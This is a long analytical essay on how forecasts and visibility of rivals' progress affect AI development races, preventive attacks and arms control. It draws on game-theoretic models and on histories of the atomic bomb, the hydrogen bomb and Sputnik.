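In *Racing to Ruin*, restraint by one firm can lead the other to hold back too. Two firms advance at the same speed until they stop, and neither can restart. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. While either firm is still advancing, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. The rate of disaster, called the hazard, depends on the more advanced firm's technology. Once both have stopped, the danger ends and they keep earning profits.

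Suppose firm A has stopped developing its AI and firm B has not. Another month of work would permanently raise B's profits by 3% and carry a 2% risk of disaster, so B continues. B stops once the monthly risk exceeds the monthly gain. Now suppose both firms are still developing and are equally advanced, at the point where the risk would equal the gain if the rival had stopped. A knows that if it stops, B will see this and stop too. If A continues, it faces more danger and a stronger rival. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if each firm sees the other's stop immediately, the firms do not develop the technology beyond this point in any equilibrium.

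This ceiling can still be very high. In one of the paper's examples, a firm that is one unit ahead takes 73% of the market. With the paper's illustrative values, the ceiling is about 3.5 units, and firms that reach it have run a 78% risk of disaster. If the firms could commit to stopping together at the point best for both, they would stop at about 1.0, after running a 22% risk. Under the formulas, the leading firm never stops before about 1.9 in equilibrium.

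The firms cannot hold at 1.0 because each would gain by continuing alone after seeing the other stop, and a firm that has stopped cannot restart. Seeing at once that a rival has stopped therefore limits how far the race goes, but it doesn't give the firms the outcome they would both prefer. Fudenberg and Koh expect that if firms could restart, the threat of doing so might get them to stop earlier, though it might also sustain races beyond the ceiling.

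### When news of a stop arrives late

Fudenberg and Koh then add a detection lag, so that a firm learns only after a random delay that its rival has stopped. During the delay, the firm that stopped loses ground and is still in danger because its rival keeps advancing. If the average delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain, though equilibria in which both stop still exist.

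In the paper's main illustration, if time is read in years, the hazard is 1 a year, which means a 63% chance of disaster within the first year. Racing forever becomes an equilibrium only if news of whether a rival has halted takes more than 15 years on average to arrive. No AI company could hide a halt, or its absence, for that long. But the threshold falls as firms become less patient, and would be a year and a half if they discounted the future ten times as steeply.

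When delays are short, the race eventually stops in every equilibrium, but each firm would rather the other stopped first, so the race can run past the ceiling while each waits. Fudenberg and Koh prove a limit on the average overrun, which shrinks roughly in line with the delay once the delay is very short. In the same illustration, the limit is about 15 days if news takes a day to arrive and about five months if it takes a week. These are worst cases and the typical overrun could be much smaller, but five months is a long time at such a high hazard.

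### Why faster detection can backfire

So far, each firm has been sure that its rival is rational and would stop if it saw good reason to. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that a rival might be a type that never stops, whatever it sees. They define trust as the probability that the rival is not this type.

The results fall into three zones, depending on the level of trust. With low trust, every equilibrium is an endless race. With medium trust, rational firms may stop together at once or may race forever. With high trust, an endless race between two rational firms becomes unlikely. In the same illustration, where news takes two years on average to arrive, the low zone ends at about 9% trust and the high zone begins at about 17%. At 50% trust, the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most about 4%.

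Faster news helps a firm that is thinking of stopping first, because a rational rival will follow sooner. But it can undermine a plan for two firms to stop together on an agreed day. Each firm could instead keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. When news is slow, waiting for confirmation means running the risk of disaster for longer. When news is faster, the added risk is small enough that each firm prefers to wait. Neither then stops on the agreed day, and both wait indefinitely for news that the other has stopped.

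Faster detection can first prevent firms from stopping together and then make it possible for them to stop one after the other. Suppose each firm thinks there is an 8% chance that its rival is rational. If detection takes more than about 28 months on average, the firms can still stop together. If it takes between 7 and 28 months, every equilibrium is an endless race. Below 7 months, stopping first becomes worthwhile because a rational rival responds soon enough.

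With these values, this reversal happens only if trust is between about 7% and 12%. With a hazard of 0.6 a year, the same formulas give a range of about 34% to 42%, which is more plausible for real competitors but still narrow. Outside the range, faster detection either helps or makes no difference to which zone the firms are in. The illustration breaks one of the paper's conditions, that the discount rate must exceed the rate at which profits grow when both firms advance. The payoffs remain finite, so the argument still holds, but 7 and 28 months are not estimates for AI companies.

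At the original hazard, if trust is below about 5%, every equilibrium is an endless race even when stops are visible immediately. A forecasting tool that reports a rival's conduct faster would not help firms with so little trust, but evidence about how the rival would respond to a stop might.

### Pacing as an equilibrium

Fudenberg and Koh's second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, appeared in September 2026, shortly after Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for pacing. Firms in this model can change speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety work advances steadily, but more slowly than a firm at full speed. Danger arises only when the leading firm's capability exceeds what safety work can handle, and it lasts until safety catches up, even if the firms have paused.

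Under the pacing strategy, two firms with equal capabilities advance exactly as fast as safety does. If they are slightly above the safe limit, they pause until safety catches up, but if they are too far above it, they race. A firm that is behind races to catch up, while the leader decides whether to wait. Being behind doesn't discourage the laggard in this model, and letting it catch up is part of how restraint begins.

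Suppose a year of full-speed work multiplies a firm's profits by about 2.7 if its rival stands still, but raises them by only about 10% if the rival keeps up. Suppose also that safety advances at half of full speed and that the hazard is constant above the limit. If both firms pace, each gives up about 5 percentage points of profit growth a year, so pacing together is better than racing together if racing would carry a hazard above 0.05 a year, or about a 5% chance of disaster within a year. But a firm that slows down alone sees its profits shrink by about a third each year, so it will do that only if the hazard exceeds 0.5 a year, or about a 39% chance of disaster within a year.

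Firms that are level with each other can't sustain pacing when the hazard is below 5%, and racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium when it is above 50%. Between those values, pacing and racing are both equilibria, and each firm does whatever it expects the other to do. In one example from this range, a leader that waits for a rival that never slows down ends up only 1.5% worse off than if it had raced, which is enough to stop it from waiting.

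Across much of this range, firms can also sustain pacing by promising to race forever if either stops pacing. This works whenever both prefer pacing together to racing together. The paper finds that faster safety progress, a higher hazard and more patience all make pacing easier to sustain. With the numbers above, a forecast that lowered both firms' estimate of the hazard from 8% to 3% would make pacing impossible to sustain, even if it gave no information about who was ahead.

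### Six hidden months

A firm's threat to race if its rival breaks their agreement deters cheating only if the firm finds out in time, and in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* the firm may see only the models its rival has released.

Suppose two rivals, A and B, are level, both work at half speed for safety, and each keeps a new model private for six months. B secretly switches to full speed. In the next six months, B does six months' worth of full-speed work and A does three. B's releases then begin to show that it has cheated, and A goes to full speed too. Both now move equally fast, so B keeps a lead worth three months of full-speed work. In general, the lead equals the lag before release multiplied by the difference between full speed and the safe speed.

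Whether those three months make cheating worthwhile depends on the hazard. With the profit figures above and a discount rate of 20% a year, the paper's formula implies that pacing can survive a lag of up to about five months if the hazard is 8% a year, so a six-month lag makes it unsustainable. If the hazard is 10%, the limit is about eight months and pacing survives. Pacing fails at any lag if the hazard is below 5%, and survives at any lag if it is above 50%.

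The paper proposes revealing internal progress before release. An outside evaluator inside each company could report on its unreleased models, which would shorten the lag. If reports came monthly, B's secret lead would amount to about half a month of full-speed work. A forecasting tool that could reliably infer a rival's unreleased capabilities from outside would have a similar effect.

The model may understate the gains from cheating. It assumes that a private AI model brings no profit or danger until release. But a company can use a private AI model to speed up its own research, so B's lead could keep growing after A responds. The private AI model could also cause an accident before A knows it exists.

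### Knowing the gap and knowing the conduct

In the one-shot models, a competitor could use information about a rival's capability only to judge how much it would gain by cutting safety. Stafford and Trager point out that competitors who meet repeatedly can also use it to enforce cooperation, because a competitor can punish a breach only if it learns of it. The information also lets competitors reward restraint, since one that is deciding whether to slow down knows that its rival will see this and can safely do the same.

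Several estimates of the gap over time can show whether a rival is pacing, which a single estimate can't. In six months, B should advance by three months' worth of full-speed work if it is pacing at half speed, and by six if it is cheating. Estimates that are often wrong by two months in either direction would make these cases hard to tell apart. After a year the difference is six months' worth, which is easier to see, but by then B has its lead if it cheated. Forecasts intended to support pacing therefore need to be more precise than those used only to identify who is ahead.

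False alarms could be just as damaging. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model may learn late that a rival has stopped or cheated, but they never receive false reports. Suppose A checks B every month with a tool that wrongly reports cheating 2% of the time, and A has promised to race forever after any breach. An honest B has about a 48% chance of getting through three years without a false alarm. Firms could ask for a second check or use a milder punishment, but the milder punishment would also deter less. Of these models, Stafford and Trager's comes closest to this problem, with a pact that collapses through bad luck.

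### Two rivals, a known hazard and a shared fear

The case for visibility in Fudenberg and Koh's papers rests on assumptions that may not hold for AI, including that there are only two players. The proof that visible stops limit the race extends to any number of firms, because the last firm still racing will stop on its own and the others can foresee this. Trust is harder to extend to many firms. If a company has five rivals and each is independently 90% likely to stop when others do, the chance that all five would stop is only 59%.

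*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models three labs that each choose a fixed share of their computing power for research, so none can respond to the others over time. When they race, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates the engineering of AI to AI that outperforms the best human scientists. Under a common rule they would take 69 months. If one lab alone adopts the slower pace, the other two slow down only part of the way. These figures are illustrative, because they start from a scenario's guess that racing carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. But the result fits the one-shot models, where restraint achieves little because rivals can't make their own restraint depend on it.

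In the same model, the race disappears if every lab publishes its research findings immediately, because no lab can get ahead. A forecast would show a lagging lab how far its rivals have got but would not give it their findings, so the lab would still be behind.

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model also know the hazard and agree on it, whereas AI developers disagree about the danger. Suppose A thinks racing carries a 2% hazard a year and B thinks it is 10%. On the figures used above, A would rather race even if it could perfectly observe that B was pacing, so better monitoring wouldn't change its mind. A forecast of the danger that both accepted might change A's mind, but only if it was closer to B's estimate than to A's.

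Even agreement that the danger is high might not stop the race. Fudenberg and Koh consider a variant in which existing systems remain risky even after firms stop. Firms then stop when the risk grows quickly enough as they advance. If the risk is high but no longer growing, they carry on, and a higher level of background risk makes them race for longer because they have less to lose.

Finally, both firms in these models fear the disaster more than anything their rival could do to them. A firm that falls behind earns less but still earns something, so it would rather stop when its rival does than run a large risk alone. That may describe companies that could accept second place. A government with enmity close to 1 has much less reason to stop, and if it saw its rival stop, it might conclude that it could now win.

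## Theories of preventive attack and arms control

Unlike the companies in the race models, a government that sees a rival pulling ahead can attack it. Whether better information makes an attack more or less likely depends on why states fight. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) starts from the fact that war is costly, so two rational states should almost always have some settlement that both prefer to fighting.

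Suppose states A and B dispute a territory worth 100. If they fight, A has a 60% chance of winning it, and each side suffers losses worth 10. Fighting is worth 50 to A and 30 to B, so both would prefer any division that gives A between 50 and 70.

Fearon finds two main reasons they might fight anyway. One is that states have private information and a motive to lie about it. Suppose B has secretly built up its army and A's real chance of winning is only 30%. Fighting is now worth 60 to B, while A still expects 50 from it, so no division of 100 satisfies both. B could tell A about its army, but a weak B would make the same claim to get a better deal, so A has no reason to believe it. A forecast of B's strength that both sides trusted would solve this problem.

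The other reason is that a state may be unable to credibly promise future restraint, which is called a commitment problem. Suppose A and B know everything about each other, including that in a year B will finish a weapon that cuts A's chance of winning a war from 60% to 20%. The territory yields 10 a year for ten years, and war costs each side 10. If A waits, B can offer it at most the whole first year's yield. B could then expect 62 from fighting over the remaining 90, so A would get no more than 28 of it. Waiting is worth at most 38 to A and fighting now is worth 50, so A attacks. B would gladly promise not to use its new strength, but nothing would hold it to that promise later.

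Better intelligence doesn't solve this problem and may even create it, since A would have accepted a settlement if it had not known about the weapon. Models of war usually assume that states foresee shifts in the balance of power. *Peaceful Uncertainty* argues that when states instead have to estimate these shifts from past and present capabilities, commitment problems still cause wars, but fewer than those models predict. A tool that made power shifts easy to foresee would bring the world closer to the conditions the models assume.

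*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on LessWrong, applies both of Fearon's causes of war to superintelligent AI and considers the commitment problem the more serious. Powell (2006) argues that disputes over indivisible prizes are also commitment problems, not a separate cause of war. Two states could draw lots for a prize they can't divide if each could rely on the loser to accept the result. The same reasoning would apply to a decisive lead in AI if states can't share it.

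### Forecasts that start attacks and forecasts that prevent them

The same forecast can have opposite effects, as an example with invented numbers shows. A is deciding whether to attack B's AI project before it succeeds. If A attacks, it ends the project but loses 0.20 of everything at stake. If A does not attack, it loses 0.50 when B is close to a decisive system and 0.10 when B is far from one.

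| Chance that B is close | A's expected loss from waiting | A without a forecast | A with a perfect forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.22 | Always attacks | Attacks 30% of the time |
| 20% | 0.18 | Never attacks | Attacks 20% of the time |

Without a forecast, A switches from never attacking to always attacking when the chance passes 25%. A forecast usually spares B an attack if the chance was above 25%, but exposes B to attack if it was below. A's average loss falls in both cases, from 0.20 to 0.13 in the first and from 0.18 to 0.12 in the second. Governments will therefore want such forecasts whether or not they make attacks more common.

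Mediocre forecasts can lead to more attacks than perfect ones. Suppose the chance that B is close is 20% and A's forecast is right 80% of the time. A then attacks 32% of the time, and in half of those attacks B was far off. If the forecast is right only 60% of the time, A attacks 44% of the time, and nearly three quarters of the attacks are mistakes. Compared with having no forecast, the 60% forecast lowers A's average loss only from 0.18 to 0.176, but it raises B's chance of being attacked from zero to 44%. A would ignore a forecast that is right less than 57% of the time.

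The illustration leaves out that attacks can fail. If A's attack works only half the time, it is worth making only when the expected loss from waiting is above a threshold of 0.40. Without a forecast, A attacks only if it is more than 75% sure that B is close. With a perfect forecast, it still attacks whenever B is close. Fear of retaliation also raises the threshold. As the threshold rises, the lack of a forecast prevents an attack in more cases, until the threshold passes 0.50 and A never attacks whatever it knows.

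The illustration also leaves out bargaining. If B were close, it could offer A a large share of the benefits, and A might prefer that to attacking. But A would have to trust B to keep sharing them once B was strong, which is Fearon's commitment problem again.

### A rival that decides whether to build

So far, we have assumed that B has a project whatever A does. In Debs and Monteiro's *Known Unknowns* (2014), a state chooses whether to invest in military power. If others can see this choice perfectly, there is peace, because the state knows that a large investment would provoke an attack before it made the state stronger. If the state can hide its investment, it may be tempted to present its rivals with a finished weapon. The rivals know this, so they may attack without conclusive evidence that it has invested.

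In an example using the illustration's numbers, A loses 0.20 by attacking and 0.50 if B finishes a project. B gains 0.50 by finishing, loses 0.05 by building and loses 0.30 if A attacks. A sometimes finds clear evidence of a secret project and never finds false evidence.

If A attacked only when it had evidence, and evidence was hard to find, B would always build. But if B always built, A would attack without waiting for evidence, and B would then have no reason to build. In the Nash equilibrium, each side therefore keeps the other guessing:

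| Chance that A detects a secret project | B builds | A attacks when it finds nothing | A attacks overall | B finishes in secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 90% | 90% | 4% |
| 25% | 47% | 83% | 85% | 6% |
| 50% | 57% | 50% | 64% | 14% |
| 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When A can detect a quarter of secret projects, about half of its attacks hit B when B has built nothing. Improving detection to 50% makes attacks rarer, but B also builds more often because A is more willing to wait for evidence. Once detection passes about 56%, A's evidence alone deters B, and B stops building and A stops attacking.

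The strongest theoretical case for better forecasts requires that B can be deterred from starting a dangerous project. Debs and Monteiro distinguish power shifts that come from military investment from those that come from economic growth. AI has features of both, because a company trains a larger model to sell to customers, and the same model may help an army. To deter that training, A would have to persuade B to give up an industry. If B would build the system anyway, better forecasts only help A choose when to attack. An early forecast that B is considering a dangerous project may therefore keep the peace, while a late forecast that B is about to finish one may lead A to attack.

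### How suspicion grows without news

*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), by Bas and Coe, models a rival that is already developing nuclear weapons. The rival's programme has two stages, and in each period it may advance from the first to the second, or from the second to a bomb. The other state only occasionally learns which stage the programme has reached. In the case relevant here, that state tolerates the first stage but attacks as soon as it sees the second.

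Hearing nothing also changes what the watching state believes. Suppose the programme has a 10% chance each year of reaching the second stage and, once there, a 20% chance each year of producing a bomb. By Bas and Coe's formula, the chance that the programme is in the second stage is 8% after one year without news, rises to 26% after five, and approaches 44% if the silence continues. A sign that the programme is still in the first stage resets the chance to zero.

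In the first illustration, A attacked once it was more than 25% sure that B was close. By that rule, A would attack a nuclear programme after five years without news of it. Regular news of slow progress would prevent that attack.

The same news can also help B get the bomb. Suppose A has a 10% chance each year of seeing what stage B's programme has reached, and attacks if it sees the second stage or learns nothing for five years. B gets the bomb in about 23% of cases, and A attacks in the rest. If A's chance is 40%, B gets the bomb in about 29% of cases, because A gets reassuring news more often and restarts its five-year wait. If A sees the stage every year, the figure falls to 20%. A real government would adjust the five-year rule as its intelligence improved, so these figures only illustrate the mechanism. Bas and Coe reach a similar conclusion with their full model, in which better monitoring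 may encourage states to seek the bomb.

They also compare the model with historical intelligence estimates. According to *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, Chicago Policy Review's summary of the paper, their data cover 219 cases. Preventive attacks happened in about 6% of peacetime cases where a programme seemed less than four years from success, and in 1.9% of those where it seemed further away. Governments were more than 14 times as likely to seriously consider an attack in the first group.

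This is some evidence that forecasts of when a rival will reach a dangerous capability affect the risk of attack. It isn't conclusive, because governments may be quicker to believe that an enemy is close to the bomb. Even when a programme seemed close, no attack followed in about 94% of cases, perhaps because attacks were costly or because the estimates were uncertain.

### Why states refuse inspection

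Rivals could escape the commitment problem if each could check that the other was keeping its promises. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states seldom make agreements allowing such checks because the information that proves a state's compliance may also make it easier to attack. Fear of secret cheating does not fully explain why these agreements are rare, since a state can prove its compliance by allowing inspections.

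In their model, one state may arm and the other may monitor it. A deal must meet a transparency requirement, meaning that the monitoring state is likely enough to detect cheating. It must also meet a security requirement, meaning that the monitoring state does not learn so much that it would rather attack or build up its own weapons than keep the deal.

Suppose states A and B will divide future benefits worth 10 in total. War now would be worth 5 to A and 3 to B, but war after B had new weapons would be worth 8 to B. Arming reduces B's payoff by 0.1 a round and succeeds 30% of the time, and both states value the next round at 90% of the current one. Under Coe and Vaynman's conditions, the states can make a deal without inspections if A's own spies would have at least a 56% chance of detecting cheating in each round.

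If A's spies can't do that, B has to let inspectors in. Suppose inspections make war worth 5.4 to A and 2.6 to B. A deal is still possible, but A now has to detect about 65% of cheating, because B is more exposed and has more to gain from new weapons. If inspections make war worth 5.7 to A, no deal is possible, however well A can detect cheating.

Coe and Vaynman show that when inspections give no military advantage, some deal is always possible, even if cheating would be very tempting. This is because a state that cheats under perfect monitoring is caught immediately, which leaves both sides where they would have been without the deal. Their theory therefore implies that ignorance about a rival's conduct prevents agreements only if removing that ignorance also shifts the balance of power.

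The trade-off is worse when the thing to be limited is small, quick to make, easy to spread across many sites or hard to tell from civilian goods. It is also worse when the inspected sites hold other secrets. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq, for example, obstructed the most intrusive inspections even after it had suspended its weapons programmes because it feared that the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow its government.

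AI has most of these problems. One data centre may serve hospitals, banks and an army, and copying a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) takes little time or space. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) study how technologies with both civilian and military uses affect cooperation, since states want to limit the military uses without losing the civilian ones. Their chapter in the Perry World House and RAND collection places AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because checking an agreement would require intrusive access to military and economic secrets.

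A War on the Rocks article that applies Coe and Vaynman's theory to AI adds that some nuclear agreements depended partly on both sides accepting rough equality and mutual vulnerability. A race that might give the winner a lasting monopoly may not offer that basis for restraint.

A forecasting tool that works from the outside seems to avoid this problem, because A would learn more without sending anyone into B's data centres. In Coe and Vaynman's model, better intelligence of this kind makes a deal without inspections more likely. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) explains that this may not hold for small satellites and AI, because states can use the same information for military advantage. The same tool might produce both an estimate that B is complying, which helps the deal, and a list of B's most important data centres and their weak points, which helps an attacker.

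### Information that is safer to share

These models suggest that the safest information to share is whether a rival is keeping an agreement. A needs this information to keep its own side of the deal, and if B is complying, it gives A little help in planning an attack. Sharing exact capabilities, expected completion dates and the locations of key equipment is riskier, because A can use these details to decide when and where to strike, and they may not make A much more confident that B is complying.

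When an agreement has to cover capabilities as well as conduct, a rough report of those capabilities can be safer than an exact one. Suppose B may be far from a decisive system, halfway there or close, and A would lose 0.10, 0.25 or 0.50 respectively if B succeeded. Attacking still means a loss of 0.20 for A. If A knows exactly where B is, it attacks when B is halfway or close. Now suppose A learns only whether B is close. If B is not close, and the other two cases are equally likely, A's expected loss from not attacking is 0.175, so it does not attack. The rough report therefore prevents an attack on B when it is halfway, which an exact report would have prompted.

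This works only if the line is in the right place. If attacking cost A 0.15, A would attack even after hearing that B had not crossed the line. Rough reporting also cannot protect a B that is close. If reports are voluntary, every B that has not crossed the line has a reason to say so, and A can infer that a B that says nothing has crossed it.

A third party can reduce the remaining danger by inspecting the sites and reporting only a yes-or-no finding. In Coe and Vaynman's account, inspectors may be spies for the monitoring state who recruit sources or choose targets. A third party that answers to both sides would reveal much less, provided that neither side could bribe or hack it. The auditor in Forethought's coordination sketches would work like this.

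Less harmful inspections would also make a refusal stronger evidence that a state is building a weapon. Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser (2017) model a state that may be building a bomb and an enemy that can demand to inspect its facilities. The enemy has imperfect intelligence and doesn't know whether inspection would harm the other state a lot or a little, so a refusal could come from a state that is only protecting unrelated secrets. If a trusted third party kept that harm small for every honest state, fewer of them would refuse.

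### Deterring AI projects by threatening sabotage

One proposal for AI relies on rivals seeing each other's projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then led the data company Scale AI, argue that a state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligent AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by anything from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and hope the prospect of sabotage would deter anyone from trying.

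The logic and its weak point are both close to Debs and Monteiro's. If A reliably sees B's project, B has little reason to start it. If A sees only some of what B does, A sometimes attacks without evidence and B sometimes builds in secret, as in the upper rows of the table. A huge data centre is hard to hide, but a new training method can stay inside a company until release, as the one behind OpenAI's o1 did. A could therefore have a good view of B's chips and buildings but a poor view of the ideas that determine what they can do. Better forecasts of unreleased capabilities would strengthen the proposal more than better counts of chips would.

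A second weakness is that sabotage may only delay a project. Suppose a cyberattack on B's project would lower A's payoff by 0.20 but give A a 30% chance to catch up before B finishes, which would spare A a loss of 0.50. The attack would spare A 0.15 on average, which is less than 0.20, so A would be better off not attacking, and B has no reason to fear the threat.

If a deniable cyberattack lowers A's payoff by only 0.05 and stops the project, A gains by attacking even a rival that is far from finishing, so a forecast would make no difference to its decision. Karl Mueller explains in his chapter of the Perry World House and RAND collection that such attacks are hard to deter because B can't credibly threaten to punish an attacker it can't identify.

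Mueller sorts the ways to prevent attacks on AI projects into three groups: making attacks fail, threatening retaliation and offering rewards for restraint. The first includes hardening data centres and concealing them. Concealment works by keeping rivals ignorant, so a better forecasting tool would undo it. Hardening raises the cost of an attack. If it raised A's cost from 0.20 to 0.60 in the illustration, A would not attack even if it knew that B was close, and B could safely let A see its progress. But A would then lose the threat of attack that might have kept B from building the system.

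How much A thinks it would lose matters as much as what it can see. Mueller stresses that leaders act on what they believe about the technology, so the fear of a disarming first strike could provoke an attack even if such a strike were impossible. Fearon argues in his own chapter of the collection that such a strike is close to impossible, because a state could not test it in advance and the target could use decoys, randomise its movements, disconnect critical systems from networks or deliver its weapons in other ways. In his view, even a state with a large AI lead couldn't safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

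If governments accepted Fearon's argument, the 0.50 in the illustration would shrink and so would the motive to attack. In another chapter, Miles Brundage warns that if they don't, a state that thinks a rival is about to neutralise its nuclear weapons may feel it must strike first. A credible forecast of how advanced AI could affect nuclear deterrence might therefore prevent more attacks than a forecast of who will build it first.

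### Whether speed could replace forecasts

In her chapter, Sarah Kreps argues that most of the danger comes before AGI arrives, when states don't know their rivals' capabilities or intentions and may miscalculate. A faster and more transparent race could therefore be more stable, because it would shorten this period and give states a shared understanding of the risks. She also suggests that AGI could improve prediction and reduce misunderstandings.

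Bas and Coe's model offers some support for Kreps's argument. In the model, suspicion grows with each year without news, so a shorter period of uncertainty leaves less time for a mistaken attack. But speed worsens Fearon's second cause of war, the commitment problem. If a rival's power will jump within months, a government has less time to negotiate and more reason to act before the jump. Kreps's argument is therefore strongest if the main danger is private information, and weakest if everyone can see what is coming but nobody can credibly promise restraint.

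Brundage also objects that the speed is dangerous in itself, because it pushes companies and countries to cut corners on safety. The editors think the choice between the two views partly depends on whether competitive pressure makes transparency less likely, and it probably does. A company that fears losing its lead has more reason to hide its methods, so speeding up the race may not make it more transparent.

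Kreps wants speed because it would bring clarity, but better forecasts could provide some of that clarity without a faster race. They would have to arrive during the ambiguous period, which rules out waiting for AGI to produce them, and cover what rivals intend as well as what they can build. States with such forecasts would have more time to agree on inspections if the race were slower, whereas in a fast race a state that learned its rival was close might have time for little except an attack.

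## What intelligence did to weapons programmes in war and Cold War

Governments have several times learned how far a rival's weapons programme had actually progressed, and were sometimes relieved and sometimes alarmed. Declassified records from the Second World War and the Cold War show what officials believed before they found out and what they did afterwards.

### A German bomb that never existed

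In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who directed the University of Chicago's part of the American atomic bomb project, warned that Germany could be dropping atomic bombs on the United States in 1943, a year before American bombs would be ready. The history blog Restricted Data points out that Compton had seen no intelligence about German work. He assumed that German scientists knew as much as he did and might have started earlier. American fears peaked that summer, partly because the Americans had just become convinced that they could build a bomb, and they reasoned that Germany could too.

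German scientists did know about as much. But in the same year they concluded that a bomb would take an immense effort that Germany couldn't manage, and that nobody else was likely to succeed either, so Germany kept only a modest project on nuclear reactors. The Americans overestimated the Germans and responded by moving from research to production, while the Germans underestimated the Americans and reduced their effort. An accurate forecast of American progress might have given Germany a reason to try harder.

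Evidence that Germany was not close to a bomb reached the Allies over more than a year. By the end of 1943, British intelligence, which had a spy at a German scientific publisher, had concluded that the German project was making no real progress. It could easily follow the movements of Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading physicist, and it saw no sign of the industrial plant that a bomb would need. In January 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, agreed that a German atomic weapon was unlikely but would not rule one out. In November 1944 Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of a mission that searched German laboratories behind the advancing Allied armies, concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to have one soon. By the spring of 1945 the mission had seized enough material and scientists to be sure.

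The project went on after Germany had dropped out. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, was the only scientist who then left Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. In *Rotblat Account*, he explains why others stayed. Most often they wanted to find out whether their calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought the majority were content to let others decide how to use their work.

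The project had also acquired other purposes by then, so news about Germany could remove only one of the reasons for building the bomb. Rotblat recalls Groves remarking in March 1944 that the real point of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. The government's science chief, Vannevar Bush, had told President Roosevelt in 1943 that the emphasis would shift if the target were Japan.

Even that reason was hard to remove completely. Suppose Groves thought that facing a German bomb without an American one would be 100 times as bad as wasting the resources needed to continue the project. He should then have continued as long as he thought the chance of a German bomb was above 1%. British intelligence might have lowered his estimate from 50% to 2%, but it could hardly have lowered it below 1%, because a spy who sees no project may just have missed it. Restricted Data adds that the remaining doubt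 was convenient for Groves, since the prospect of a German bomb could justify nearly anything.

Accurate information might have mattered more at the start. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Albert Einstein, who had helped to alert Roosevelt, as saying after the war that he would have done nothing to help build the bomb if he had known Germany would fail. But nobody could have known that in 1939, when Germany had not yet decided whether to build one.

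### The Soviet test and the hydrogen bomb

American analysts made the opposite mistake about the Soviet Union. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) describes how their forecasts became more precise but less accurate. In October 1946 they expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they thought mid-1953 was the most probable date and mid-1950 the earliest possible one. They repeated this forecast on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb.

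The Soviet government didn't announce the test. Burr (2009), introducing a collection of declassified documents, describes how the United States detected it. On 3 September an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska caught radioactive particles in its filters. The detection system was new, and natural events such as earthquakes had caused all 111 of its earlier alerts. Further flights and laboratory analysis confirmed the test, and President Truman announced it on 23 September. Burr thinks the announcement probably stunned Stalin, who hadn't known that the Americans could detect a test and had wanted to avoid giving them a reason to speed up their weapons programme.

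They did speed up. On 5 October Lewis Strauss, a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, urged an intensive effort to build a hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon that nobody yet knew how to make. The commission's scientific advisers, led by Robert Oppenheimer, all hoped to avoid developing it. On 31 January 1950 three senior officials met Truman to settle the matter. McGeorge Bundy, later national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, writes in The New York Review of Books that Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, everyone nodded, and he said the United States had no choice. The meeting lasted seven minutes, and according to Oxford University Press's blog Truman had made up his mind beforehand.

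This is the clearest recorded case in which accurate news about a rival intensified a race. But better information about Soviet plans would probably not have changed Truman's decision. Advisers to his secretary of state assumed that the Soviet Union was already going ahead, and Bundy finds no sign that Stalin's government hesitated.

The forecast that might have mattered was how long the United States itself would need to catch up if the Soviet Union tested a hydrogen bomb first. The physicist Herbert York later compared the two programmes' tests and concluded that if the Americans had done nothing until the first Soviet thermonuclear test, they would still have had plenty of time to match it, and that their much larger stockpile of ordinary atomic bombs would have protected them meanwhile. Bundy accepts York's technical argument but thinks a president who had held back would have suffered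 terrible political damage at home once the Soviets appeared to be ahead.

Bundy thinks Truman never heard the best option. Two of the commission's advisers, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, had suggested inviting other countries to join a pledge not to build the hydrogen bomb, and noted that existing methods would probably detect another country's test. Neither side could be sure its bomb worked without testing it, so a test ban could have stopped both programmes without inspectors on Soviet soil. Bundy admits that the details partly reflect hindsight, and nobody can know whether Stalin would have agreed. Still, the detection system that prompted the American programme could also have been used to verify an agreement to stop it.

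Secrecy helped to keep the idea out of the discussion. Only a handful of people took part in the debate, and even George Kennan, who headed policy planning at the State Department, did not know how many atomic bombs the United States had. Burr also lists the test among the factors that prompted NSC 68, a government report of April 1950 that called for massive military spending.

### Sputnik and the missile gap

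In the mid-1950s the United States also underestimated the Soviet satellite programme, and President Eisenhower gave little priority to speeding up the American one. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. The Americans then hurried to launch their own, failing in December and succeeding in January 1958.

Sputnik was launched on an R-7, an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) that could also carry a nuclear warhead (Muszyński-Sulima, 2023, *Cold War in Space*). Many Americans concluded that the Soviet Union led in missiles as well as in space. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this belief by claiming that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. Emery-Xu and colleagues think he hoped the Americans would feel too far behind to compete, but the boast gave them a reason to build more missiles.

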